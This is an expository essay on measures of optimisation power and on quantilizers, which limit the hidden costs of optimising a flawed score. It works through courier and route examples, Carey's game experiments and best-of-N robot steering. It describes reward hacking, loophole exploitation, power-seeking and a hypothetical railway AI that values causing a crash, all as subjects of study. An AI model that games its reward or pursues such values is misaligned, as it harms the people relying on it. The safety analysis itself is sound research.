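Economics has a close precedent for treating a reference as a utility function. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) shows that a gamble's expected utility can be interpreted as its chance of doing at least as well as an independent random benchmark. The paper rescales the utility function to run from 0 to 1, so that it has the form of a cumulative probability distribution. The couriers' utilities become 0, 0.75 and 1, which describe a benchmark that delivers 75% of parcels the next day and 25% the same day. A matches or beats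 this benchmark 75% of the time and B 50%, the same 3:2 ratio as their expected utilities.

Bits can reproduce the utilities too. If the reference is a postal service that loses seven parcels in eight and splits the rest evenly between next-day and same-day delivery, the three outcomes get 0, 3 and 4 bits, so A scores 3 and B scores 2. Average bits are always an expected utility, but the reference determines the utility function, which need not match what anyone wants. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that people avoid risk because their benchmark is pessimistic, with the worst outcomes the most likely. Similarly, the safe courier scores higher here because the reference loses most of its parcels.

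### Trying to use the real utilities

An obvious remedy is to make the score depend on how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from the intuition that the second best of three outcomes should earn more credit when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. It tries replacing the tail probability with a share of utility. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome and averages these utilities under the reference distribution. The score is minus the logarithm of the fraction of this average that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

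Under the uniform reference, the couriers' outcomes contribute to the average in the proportions 0, 3 and 4. Same-day delivery scores −log₂(4/7) = 0.81 bits, but next-day delivery scores zero, because the two together account for the whole average. A therefore scores 0 and B scores 0.40, so the reversal remains. The second best of three outcomes always scores zero, however close it is to the best, which defeats the purpose of the formula.

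The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. If we add a fourth outcome, worth −1,000 and with zero probability under the reference and both couriers, the other outcomes are weighted in the proportions 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, and the scores rise to 0.58 and 0.79. They move closer to ordinary bits because the weights are now nearly equal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rightly rejects the formula for this sensitivity, but it wrongly says that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low.

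John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, proposes measuring optimisation by how short a description of the world becomes, using a code that gives short descriptions to the states the agent wants. For someone who wants a house, the code would describe a finished house in fewer bits than the timber it was built from. The code comes from a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. For the couriers, the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, so the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. A's results take 1.64 bits to describe and B's take 2.64 on average.

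The order is now right, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that the gap is the difference in expected utility, here 3 − 2 = 1. Doubling every utility would double the gap to 2 bits without changing any preference. A utility function represents the same preferences when multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. The proposal can rank agents without a reference distribution, but the size of its bits is arbitrary.

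### Six conditions

*Optimisation Measures* asks what a satisfactory measure would have to look like. It considers a score that depends on the reference, the agent's distribution over outcomes and the utility function, and it sets six formal conditions:

- Small changes in any of the three change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
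- Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- An agent with the same expected utility as the reference scores zero.
- An agent with higher expected utility than another scores higher.
- If an agent chooses at random between two ways of acting, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how often it uses each.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", which rules out merely restating expected utility.

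Average bits fail three of the six requirements. A higher expected utility can bring a lower score, as in the courier example. The measure is also discontinuous. If the value of next-day delivery rises gradually from 3 to 4, same-day delivery scores 1.58 bits against the uniform reference until the two tie, when its score drops to 0.58. An agent that copies the uniform reference scores 0.72 bits, but it should score zero.

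In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair suggests subtracting the average score of a system's default behaviour, which would correct the zero point. But subtracting that average, 0.72, from both couriers' scores gives A −0.14 and B 0.07. A then counts as making things worse and B as making them better, although A raises expected utility above the reference's 2.33 and B lowers it.

The six conditions together leave very little choice. By the last one, the score must be an average, over the agent's outcomes, of some number v attached to each outcome. Since a higher expected utility must bring a higher score, v must rank all gambles exactly as the utility function u does. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two functions which do this differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The requirement that the reference's expected utility score zero then fixes the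 constant, which leaves

score = α × (the agent's expected utility − the reference's expected utility),

where α is positive and may depend on the reference and on u, but not on the agent.

Under any such measure, changing the reference can move the zero point and stretch the scale, but it cannot reorder two agents with the same utility function, as it can when optimisation is measured in bits. However, the score no longer measures how rare a result is. *Optimisation Measures* calls the proof "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet the six conditions and also be interesting, but leaves open that a clever choice of α might yield such a measure.

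One of Altair's own attempts, from 2012, divides the gain by the size of the reference's expected utility. This breaks the condition about adding constants. A scores 0.29 under the uniform reference, but adding 10 to every utility reduces that to 0.05. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the reference, which meets all six conditions as long as the reference's utility varies. A is then 0.39 standard deviations above average under the uniform reference, and B is 0.20 below. This is a sensible way to report a gain, but it measures improvement relative to the reference's usual spread, not how small a target the agent hit.

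Another commenter doubts that the score should follow expected utility. They ask why, for someone who wants to maximise income, robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it should count as less optimisation than doing a menial job that pays more. The reply under *Optimisation Measures* concedes that optimisation power may be about how difficult a result is to achieve, but suggests that we may want to give credit only for useful difficulty. The conditions are therefore based on expected utility, whereas bits measure how rare a result is. Someone who wants to know how rare B's results are can accept its 0.79 bits, as long as they don't take the figure to mean that B is the better courier.

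### The smallest change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, proposes a measure that gives up the sixth condition and keeps the other five. He defines the disturbance from the reference distribution p to a new distribution p′ as KL(p‖p′), which ignores goals. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance of the reference that would give an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. If the agent does worse than the reference, its score is minus the smallest disturbance of the agent's own distribution that would bring expected utility back up to the reference's level.

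If the reference is uniform, the smallest change from it that matches A's expected utility of 3 is to lose 1/6 of parcels, deliver 1/3 the next day and deliver 1/2 the same day. That change is 0.14 bits, which is A's score. A's actual behaviour is much further from the reference, since A never loses a parcel or delivers on the same day, but the measure counts only the change needed to reach the same expected utility.

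| Measure | A, uniform reference | B, uniform reference | A, postal service | B, postal service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | 2.32 | 1.66 |
| Standard deviations gained | 0.39 | −0.20 | 1.62 | 0.92 |
| Garrabrant's measure, in bits | 0.14 | −0.02 | 1.19 | 0.38 |

Garrabrant's measure ranks A above B under both references, as any measure that follows expected utility must. But A's score is more than eight times as high against the postal service as against the uniform reference, and B goes from slightly harmful against the uniform reference to helpful against the postal service.

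Without the sixth condition, a score describes a whole distribution and cannot be built up from scores for single outcomes. Suppose there are only two outcomes, equally likely under the reference. An agent that gets the better one 80% of the time scores 0.32 bits, and an agent that copies the reference scores 0. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which of these two agents to imitate gets the better outcome 65% of the time and scores 0.07 bits, not 0.16, the average of their scores. *Optimisation Measures* compares this to having Shannon's entropy, which describes a whole distribution, without his measure of the information in a single event.

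KL(p‖p′) averages over the reference's outcomes, so it is infinite if p′ gives zero probability to anything that the reference can produce. An agent that is certain to get the best outcome therefore scores infinitely many bits, even when there are only three outcomes. If we swap the two distributions, the average runs over p′ instead, and a courier that always delivers the same day scores 1.58 bits against the uniform reference, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. For a single choice by an agent that does better than chance, the swapped version with a uniform reference also equals the maximum entropy measure of MacDermott and colleagues.

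### Whether an ordering is enough

Altair argues that optimisation does not require utilities. In *Draft*, he defines optimisation as movement up an ordering of states and says this ordering is "emphatically not a utility function".

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that an ordering cannot compare agents whose results vary. In its example, one agent reaches the best or third-best state at even odds, and another reaches the second-best or fourth-best. The objection slightly overstates the problem, because the ordering alone shows that the first agent dominates if the second reaches the second-best state at most half the time. If the second agent reaches it more often than that, neither dominates and the objection holds.

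Even when nothing is random, an ordering of states does not determine how to compare sequences of states over time. Suppose one agent keeps the world at the fifth rung of a ladder for three days, and another keeps it at the second rung for a day and the ninth for two. Averaging the rungs would treat the distances between them as meaningful, which they are not in an ordering. One can still compare the worst days, which favours the first agent, or the median days, which favours the second, but the ordering gives no basis for choosing between these comparisons. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* reproduces a comment in which Altair says he never combines states over time, because only the later state matters. If an agent values having had a good Monday, its memory of Monday is part of the state on Wednesday. That seems right for a whole system, but the ordering must then cover the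 agent's mind as well as its surroundings, and one still has to choose the time at which to assess the state.

Replying under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair says that random outcomes concern agents and not optimisation in general. He gives an example with five states. One action leads to the second-worst state with 30% probability and the second-best with 70%. Another leads to the worst with 40% probability and the best with 60%. An agent needs utilities to choose between these actions. Natural selection and gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce error, don't have to make such a choice. Altair adds that he works entirely in deterministic settings, where a system follows a single path.

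Within those settings his defence succeeds, because a higher-ranked outcome never gets fewer bits. The reversal appears only when bits are averaged over several possible outcomes. In Altair's example, if the reference makes the five states equally likely, the second action averages 1.39 bits and the first 1.02. If the reference produces the worst state 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the first action averages 3.02 bits and the second 2.59. The numbers that Altair says an agent needs then come from the reference, without any check on what the agent wants. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* makes the related point that adding up bits over time turns the problem into maximising a reward, with the bits as the reward.

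Altair's group, Dovetail, concedes that measuring the strength of optimisation takes more than an ordering. On its page *Order-theoretic optimization*, the group defends orderings mainly for their generality, since a theorem that assumes less about a system applies to more systems.

Other work from Dovetail uses numerical values and seeks conclusions that hold for every reference distribution. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimiser as something that starts from a reference distribution giving weight to all states and, as its power grows, shifts probability towards states it values. Expected value, measured by the optimiser's own values, must never fall, and in the limit all the probability must go to states of nearly the highest value. They call a set of values catastrophic if every optimiser with those values, starting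 from any reference, would drive expected human value to its minimum given unlimited power.

Their example is a railway junction where an AI sets two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. With enough power, it will cause the crash if the starting distribution gives the crash any probability. With limited power, the chance of a crash depends on the starting distribution. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe reweights states, here by a factor of e^(k × value), where k is its power, as the KL penalty reweights a language model's responses. At k = 10, the chance of a crash is 70% if all four settings start out equally likely. If the crash starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and the other three settings share the rest equally, the chance is 0.7%.

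## Choosing from the best of what humans would do

Given enough power, the optimiser in the railway example is almost certain to cause the crash, even if its starting distribution makes crashes very rare. Taylor designed the quantilizer to avoid this near-certainty. If the reference distribution gives the crash a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of that distribution causes it at most one time in 100, however much it values crashes.

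In the paper MIRI announced, Taylor suggests using human behaviour as the reference, weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019) calls q the leniency in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* When q = 1 the agent imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it settles on the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

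Suppose drivers cross a town by four routes, listed here from quickest to slowest: the motorway on 2% of trips, the ring road on 5%, the canal road on 13% and the high street on 80%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the quickest 10% of trips, which are all the motorway and ring road trips and 3 of the canal road's 13 percentage points. It then multiplies these shares by ten so that they add up to 100%. It takes the motorway 20% of the time, the ring road 50% and the canal road 30%, and never takes the high street.

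If several actions tie at the cut-off, Taylor and Carey order them arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to their reference probabilities.

### Limiting hidden costs

In this example, the motorway and the ring road became ten times likelier and the canal road 2.3 times likelier. No action can become more than 1/q times likelier, because the quantilizer only discards actions and then scales up the rest by 1/q. Now suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the score leaves out. If D(a) is the action's probability under the reference and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

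Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference distribution's, so at most ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01.

Suppose 1% of human actions carry a hidden loss of 100 and the rest carry none. People then lose 1 on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 10. It loses exactly 10 if all the harmful actions rank in the top tenth, since they then make up a tenth of what it draws from. If harm is unrelated to the score, the harmful actions still make up 1% of the top tenth, and the loss stays at 1.

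Suppose the reference is random action and 30% of actions are harmful. The reference then loses 30 on average, and the bound for q = 0.1 is 300. No action loses more than 100, so this bound is uninformative. More generally, the guarantee is informative only if q is larger than the share of harmful actions in the reference, which means q must be above 0.01 for the human reference and above 0.3 for random action.

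A 0.1-quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of the reference distribution, so each of its actions scores at least 3.3 bits of optimisation. If actions are finely graded, the average is about 4.8 bits. Halving q adds one bit and doubles the hidden harm that the bound allows.

### Why no other agent does better

Suppose designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative, and they want the agent's expected cost to be at most ten times the reference distribution's, whatever the hidden cost is. Then the agent must not take any action with more than ten times its probability under the reference distribution. If the agent were twenty times as likely to take some action, and only that action had a hidden cost, its expected cost would be twenty times the reference distribution's.

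Under this cap, the agent gets the highest expected score by giving the best action ten times its reference probability, then doing the same for the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. A 0.1-quantilizer does exactly this. Taylor's optimality result follows, which is that no agent that meets the designers' demand has a higher expected score.

Best-of-10 satisfies the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer but chooses lower-ranked actions on average. If actions are finely graded, its choice beats an average of 91% of the reference distribution, compared with 95% for the quantilizer.

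A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection against rare actions. The 0.1-quantilizer's divergence from its reference is 3.3 bits. Another agent with the same divergence could take a one-in-a-million action about 20% of the time, 200,000 times as often as the reference does. The quantilizer would take it at most once in 100,000 times. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, an agent that chooses the action with the best weighted sum of score and imitation has no guaranteed limit on its loss. Any one action then has probability zero under the reference, so it may cause an unlimited loss without affecting the reference's average loss.

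The theory also gives a way to choose q. If the reference's average hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose scores under the reference are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k = 1. The guaranteed value is then 49 for q = 1, 85 for q = 0.1 and −0.5 for q = 0.01, with a maximum of 86 at about q = 0.14. If k rises to 30, the best q is about 0.77, which guarantees 22, compared with 20 for plain imitation. Once k exceeds 50, every quantilizer's guarantee is negative, so the cautious choice is to do nothing if doing nothing is worth 0.

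These calculations need a value for k, but by assumption nobody can observe the hidden cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this among its objections to quantilizers, because it is unclear how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a related agent for settings where the observed reward may be wrong, and leaves open whether such an agent could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience.

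### When a quantilizer picks the wrong actions

The bound describes the worst case. A quantilizer's performance in practice depends on how good and bad actions are distributed across the scores. Suppose 90% of human actions are ordinary, with a score of 20, and 9% are skilled, with a score of 80. The remaining 1% exploit a loophole, which gives them a score of 100 and a hidden cost of 100, so their true value is zero. The middle column below gives the quantilizer's average true value for this mix. The last column gives the same average when there are no skilled actions and ordinary actions make up 99%.

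| q | True value with skilled actions | True value without skilled actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.5, the quantilizer takes too many mediocre actions, and with q = 0.01 it takes only loopholes. In between, it does nearly three times as well as imitation. When no one is skilled, only loopholes score highly, so any departure from imitation makes the outcome worse. The problem is then mainly the score, which no choice of q can fix.

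As q falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the middle column, the average score rises from 82 to 100 while the true value drops from 72 to zero. An engineer who sees only the scores gets no warning of this drop. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until a "(possibly sudden) failure".

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same patterns when engineers select more strongly among a reference model's responses. The true reward may rise and then fall, as in the middle column, or fall immediately, as in the last one. It may also rise steadily, or fall and then rise, which the paper calls "reward grokking".

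This last possibility is a reason to be careful with the obvious remedy of discarding the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom. In the example with skilled actions, drawing only from the 9% just below the loopholes would give a true value of 80. But if the loopholes sat in the middle of the ranking and the safest actions at the top, the same rule would discard the best options. Cutting off the top makes sense if one knows that the score becomes less reliable near its maximum and roughly where this begins. The ordinary quantilizer doesn't require this knowledge.

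Another design draws from all actions whose score is close to the maximum, instead of from a fixed fraction of the reference. It is less likely to select mediocre actions but more likely to select only harmful ones. In the example, a rule that accepts scores within 10% of the maximum would select only loopholes. This design also has no cap, since the actions near the maximum may be arbitrarily rare under the reference.

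It may be easier to change the task so that good, safe actions are common. Suppose a robot's job is to make one paperclip, and it gets no credit for making more. If its designers leave it suitable tools and steel, they can be fairly confident that it has a safe way to do the job, and probably many similar ways. A quantilizer then has many safe, high-scoring actions to draw from. The designers still have to trust their own judgement that a safe way exists. They could ask an AI system to map which actions score well, but not which ones carry hidden harms, because those harms are what they failed to specify.

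### What people normally do

MIRI stresses in its announcement that a quantilizer depends strongly on how its designers specify the reference. In its example, an AI whose task is to reduce cancer could adopt the perverse strategy of giving people some other fatal illness, so that fewer live long enough to get cancer. A reference based on human doctors makes this strategy extremely unlikely, and the quantilizer can raise its probability by a factor of at most 1/q. A reference of uniformly random plans would include it more often relative to plans that work, and might leave it near the top of the ranking.

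The same reasoning applies to seizing resources, which would help with many goals. MIRI expects a quantilizer to seize resources less readily if doing so is bizarre under the reference distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* nonetheless includes quantilizing among the decision rules it analyses for a tendency to seek power. Drawing from the top of a distribution protects against power-seeking only when power-seeking actions are rare in that distribution.

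A common objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they may build a maximiser to do the work for them, since maximising is one way to get a good enough result. Taylor answers that a quantilizer will seldom do this if building a maximiser is rare in its reference distribution. *Embedded Agency* replies that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers, or to remain one when it modifies itself. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on whose actions make up the reference distribution. Van drivers hardly ever build AI systems, but AI engineers routinely train systems to maximise a reward, so a quantilizer that draws on the engineers' actions could well do the same.

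Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, because two independent draws at q = 0.1 can make a pair of actions 100 times more likely than it is under the reference distribution.

Problems also arise when ordinary actions already have extreme consequences. A van that leaves a minute late might eventually cause a disaster or prevent one. Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden harm of 1,000. People neither gain nor lose on average, but the expected harm, counted separately from the benefits, is 500. That makes a 0.1-quantilizer's bound 5,000, far above the worst possible harm. If the score happens to favour the harmful half, the quantilizer causes the harm without the benefits that used to offset it.

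Taylor suggests that designers could limit the quantilizer's impact only within a chosen domain, which might preserve more of the benefits of maximising. The designers would still have to know which consequences belong in that domain.

### Hidden rewards as well as hidden costs

Carey studies the case where the score can miss good things as well as bad. He splits true performance into an explicit reward U, which is the proxy the agent receives, and a hidden reward I, which may be positive or negative. The reference distribution comes from human demonstrations, which are k-adequate if the hidden reward averages at least −k over what the demonstrators do. A teacher may therefore leave a requirement out of the stated goal, but then has to demonstrate it. Carey asks which strategy has the best guaranteed performance across all hidden rewards that meet this condition. The answer depends on how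 positive and how negative the hidden reward can be.

If the hidden reward has an upper limit c, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. A quantilizer's performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q minus c(1 − q)/q. This is Taylor's bound when c = 0, meaning there are only hidden costs. Even modest hidden benefits weaken the bound considerably. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, raising c from 0 to 10 raises the possible hidden loss from 10 to 100. For example, if people take one action a tenth of the time, at a hidden loss of 100, and gain a hidden 10 from everything else, they lose only 1 on average. If that action has the highest explicit reward, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it every time and has a hidden loss of 100.

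Carey proves that no strategy has a better guarantee than the quantilizer with the same cap on its density ratio. A strategy that takes any action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee. The best q may still be 1, which is pure imitation, because departing from imitation offers little gain and some risk when explicit rewards barely differ between actions.

If the hidden reward instead has a lower limit −c but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives the best guarantee. Imitation loses at most k and optimisation at most c. Quantilizing can lose as much as optimisation, because every action it keeps may carry the full hidden loss c if the actions it discards carry hidden benefits large enough to keep the demonstrators' average acceptable. It also earns less explicit reward than optimisation. Carey words the theorem as if every strategy's guarantee were below those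 of both imitation and optimisation, which cannot be right, since the better of these exceeds the other. His proof supports the weaker claim that no strategy can beat the better of the two.

If hidden losses and gains can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation guarantees a limit on how much worse an agent does than the demonstrators. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. Suppose the demonstrators take each of two actions half the time, and an agent takes the first 60% of the time. If the first has a hidden loss of m and the second a hidden gain of m, the demonstrators break even on average while the agent loses 0.2m, which has no upper limit.

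The table gives the guaranteed performance when the demonstrators' explicit rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 100, no action earns more than 100, and k = 1.

| Hidden reward | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Pure optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 49 | 85 | none |
| Never below −20 | 49 | 75 | 80 |
| Never below −100 | 49 | −5 | 0 |
| No limits | 49 | none | none |

The last row seems the most realistic for an agent that acts freely in the world, because such an agent can affect the distant future for good or ill. That row leaves imitation as the only option. The first row is more plausible for a limited task where doing somewhat better than a human is enough. It requires that people have put everything important into either the goal or the demonstrations, and that the agent not make rare hidden benefits rarer. Even then, departing from imitation is worthwhile only if the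 explicit reward rises steeply enough.

### Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, in each of which he gave the agents a flawed explicit reward.

In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and has to reach a finishing line on the right as quickly as possible. The explicit reward is how far right the car is at each moment, so a reinforcement learning agent that maximises it stays on the right-hand hill without crossing the line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay upright and move forwards. The explicit reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle, so an agent that maximises it leans over and falls. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the explicit reward is the score on the screen. An agent can increase this score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, so Carey subtracts a penalty for this from the true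 reward.

The reference in each game is a set of recordings of people playing. Carey played Mountain Car 901 times himself. For Hopper he reports 3,835 games, 1,462 played by him and 2,273 by a student volunteer, though these add up to 3,735. For Video Pinball he took 380 games from an existing dataset. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recordings by explicit reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to predict what the player would do next. He trained the imitator in the same way on all the recordings.

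The methods description gives a range of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds. He presumably used the plotted values, since the discussion also refers to q = 0.01.

Quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds for the imitation baseline only in Hopper.

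Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, even though the theory gives no guarantee there. The theory does give one in Video Pinball, the only one of the three environments where the hidden reward has an upper limit, because the bumper trick can only reduce the agent's reward.

The reference distribution is a likely explanation. Carey mentions that leaning forward correlates with better performance among human players of Hopper. Selecting the games with the most lean therefore selects good games, even though maximising lean without regard to human play makes the robot fall. The number of games may also matter. The top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and four games is very little data for learning to play pinball.

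The experiments also depart from the assumptions behind the bound. Carey notes that the networks learned from only a sample of human play and only approximated the quantilizer. In Hopper, players could push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, but the trained agents moved each joint by the average of the movements the network predicted. The agents could therefore make small movements that no player could make, and the cap does not cover those. The results are weak evidence for the bound, though they are reasonable evidence that learning from the best human games avoids some of the damage that maximising a bad proxy causes.

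### The price of holding back

LessWrong's page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Part of the difficulty is computation. An engineer can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the reference, scoring them and picking one of the best 100 at random. With q at one in a million, finding even one action in the top fraction takes about a million draws on average. The agent then has to search for good actions directly, and it has to select from the top fraction in proportion to the reference probabilities instead of stopping at the best action it finds.

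Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that this effort gains little for quantilizers that draw on generative models such as language models, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The bound partly supports him, since each additional bit of optimisation doubles the hidden harm it permits. But the bound gives only the maximum harm, and in the example with skilled actions the true value nearly tripled before the loopholes dominated.

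*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizing to reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. This worry is fair when the score is accurate, but maximising an inaccurate score also reduces performance.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this point from robotics, using a method related to quantilizing. A neural network turned camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision it proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, so the reference was the network's own behaviour. A simulator then scored the sequences for progress and safety. Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into this simulator, such as a robot arm that responded too strongly or too weakly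 to commands, but did not change the simulated world in which the robot acted.

Without selection, the network safely completed 43.8% of attempts across 60 tasks. Picking the best of 75 candidates raised this to 49.8% with an accurate simulator, but only to 47.0% with a faulty one. On some tasks, results got much worse with more candidates. On one, where the robot had to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75.

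The researchers also tested the robot when it accepted only movements that the simulator rated as safe. When the predicted positions of objects contained errors, the robot still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. That is an increase of about 70%, although the cap on the density ratio rose fifteenfold, from 5 to 75. These unsafe choices are a hidden cost in Taylor's sense, because the score does not measure them and harder selection produces more of them.

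Khattar and colleagues then replaced always taking the top candidate with a random draw, in which a candidate's probability rose exponentially with its score. A quantilizer would treat all candidates above a cut-off alike, but both methods aim to keep a single overrated candidate from deciding the outcome. When the arm in the scoring simulator responded too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced the share of attempts with safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. With errors in object positions, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%.

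Very soft selection lost most of the benefit, and the best degree of softness differed between errors. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so differences of about four percentage points have a standard error of nearly three. Choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the gain. Still, moderately soft selection did not reduce the robot's performance here.

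## The quantilizer as a rank-dependent decision-maker

A quantilizer's gain in score from being selective depends on how scores are spread under its reference distribution. The formula for this gain comes from economics, where it describes how people value gambles.

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability alone. Rank-dependent utility also takes into account its rank among the others, so a cautious person can give extra weight to the worst outcomes and an optimist to the best. The economist John Quiggin proposed the rule in 1982 to describe how people choose, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defended it in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* as a rational way to choose. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the two versions are formally identical.

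To value a gamble by this rule, one starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up the ranking, multiplied by w(p). Here p is the chance of doing at least that well, and w is a weighting function that never decreases and runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. For outcomes worth x₀ < x₁ < … < xₖ,

value = x₀ + w(p₁)(x₁ − x₀) + … + w(pₖ)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

If w(p) = p, this is the ordinary average. Courier B, who delivers the same day (worth 4) half the time and otherwise loses the parcel (worth 0), is then worth 2. A cautious customer with w(p) = p² values B at 4 × 0.25 = 1, while an optimist with w(p) = √p values B at about 2.8. Courier A always delivers the next day and is worth 3 under all three weightings.

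In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) developed the version in which utility equals the amount of money and only w expresses a person's attitude to risk. This version fits quantilizers if we replace money with scores.

### Selection as a weighting function

A quantilizer's expected score equals the rank-dependent value of the reference distribution for a suitable w. Suppose an action drawn from the reference reaches some score with probability p. Then w(p) is the probability that the quantilizer's action reaches it. If p is less than q, the quantilizer keeps every action that reaches the score and makes each 1/q times as likely, so this probability is p/q. If p is at least q, every action it keeps reaches the score, so the probability is 1. So w(p) = min(p/q, 1). In best-of-n, all n draws miss the score with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

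GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, prove an equivalent formula for best-of-n and identify it as the kind of distorted average that Yaari studied. Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, list both weighting functions among their standard examples. They apply the functions to losses, so min(p/q, 1) gives the average of the worst fraction q of outcomes, a common measure of financial risk. A quantilizer averages the best fraction q instead.

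| Chance under the reference of reaching a score | 0.1-quantilizer | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.9% |

Suppose actions score 0, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, for an average of 1.9. A 0.1-quantilizer always scores at least 10 and scores 100 a tenth of the time, so it averages 10 + 90 × 0.1 = 19. Best-of-10 scores at least 10 with probability 0.651 and 100 with probability 0.096, so it averages 10 × 0.651 + 90 × 0.096 ≈ 15.1.

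If the probabilities are instead 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.01%, the same 0.1-quantilizer averages only 0.19. This second reference distribution is a mixture of 99 parts worthless actions and one part the first distribution. The quantilizer would need q = 0.001, a hundredth of its former value, to average 19 again. Knowing that an agent is a 0.1-quantilizer therefore tells us little about how capable it is unless we also know its reference distribution.

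Buchak requires w to be strictly increasing, because she thinks an improvement in any possible outcome should make a gamble better. Best-of-n meets this requirement, but a quantilizer doesn't, because its w is flat above q. In the first example, raising the worst score from 0 to 5 lifts best-of-10 from 15.1 to 16.9 and leaves the 0.1-quantilizer at 19.

### What every decision-maker agrees on

Taylor's optimality result concerns expected scores, but a stronger result is easy to prove. If a policy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, and the reference reaches some score with probability p, then the policy reaches that score with probability at most min(p/q, 1). A quantilizer achieves this bound for every score, so its scores have first-order stochastic dominance over those of every other policy within the cap.

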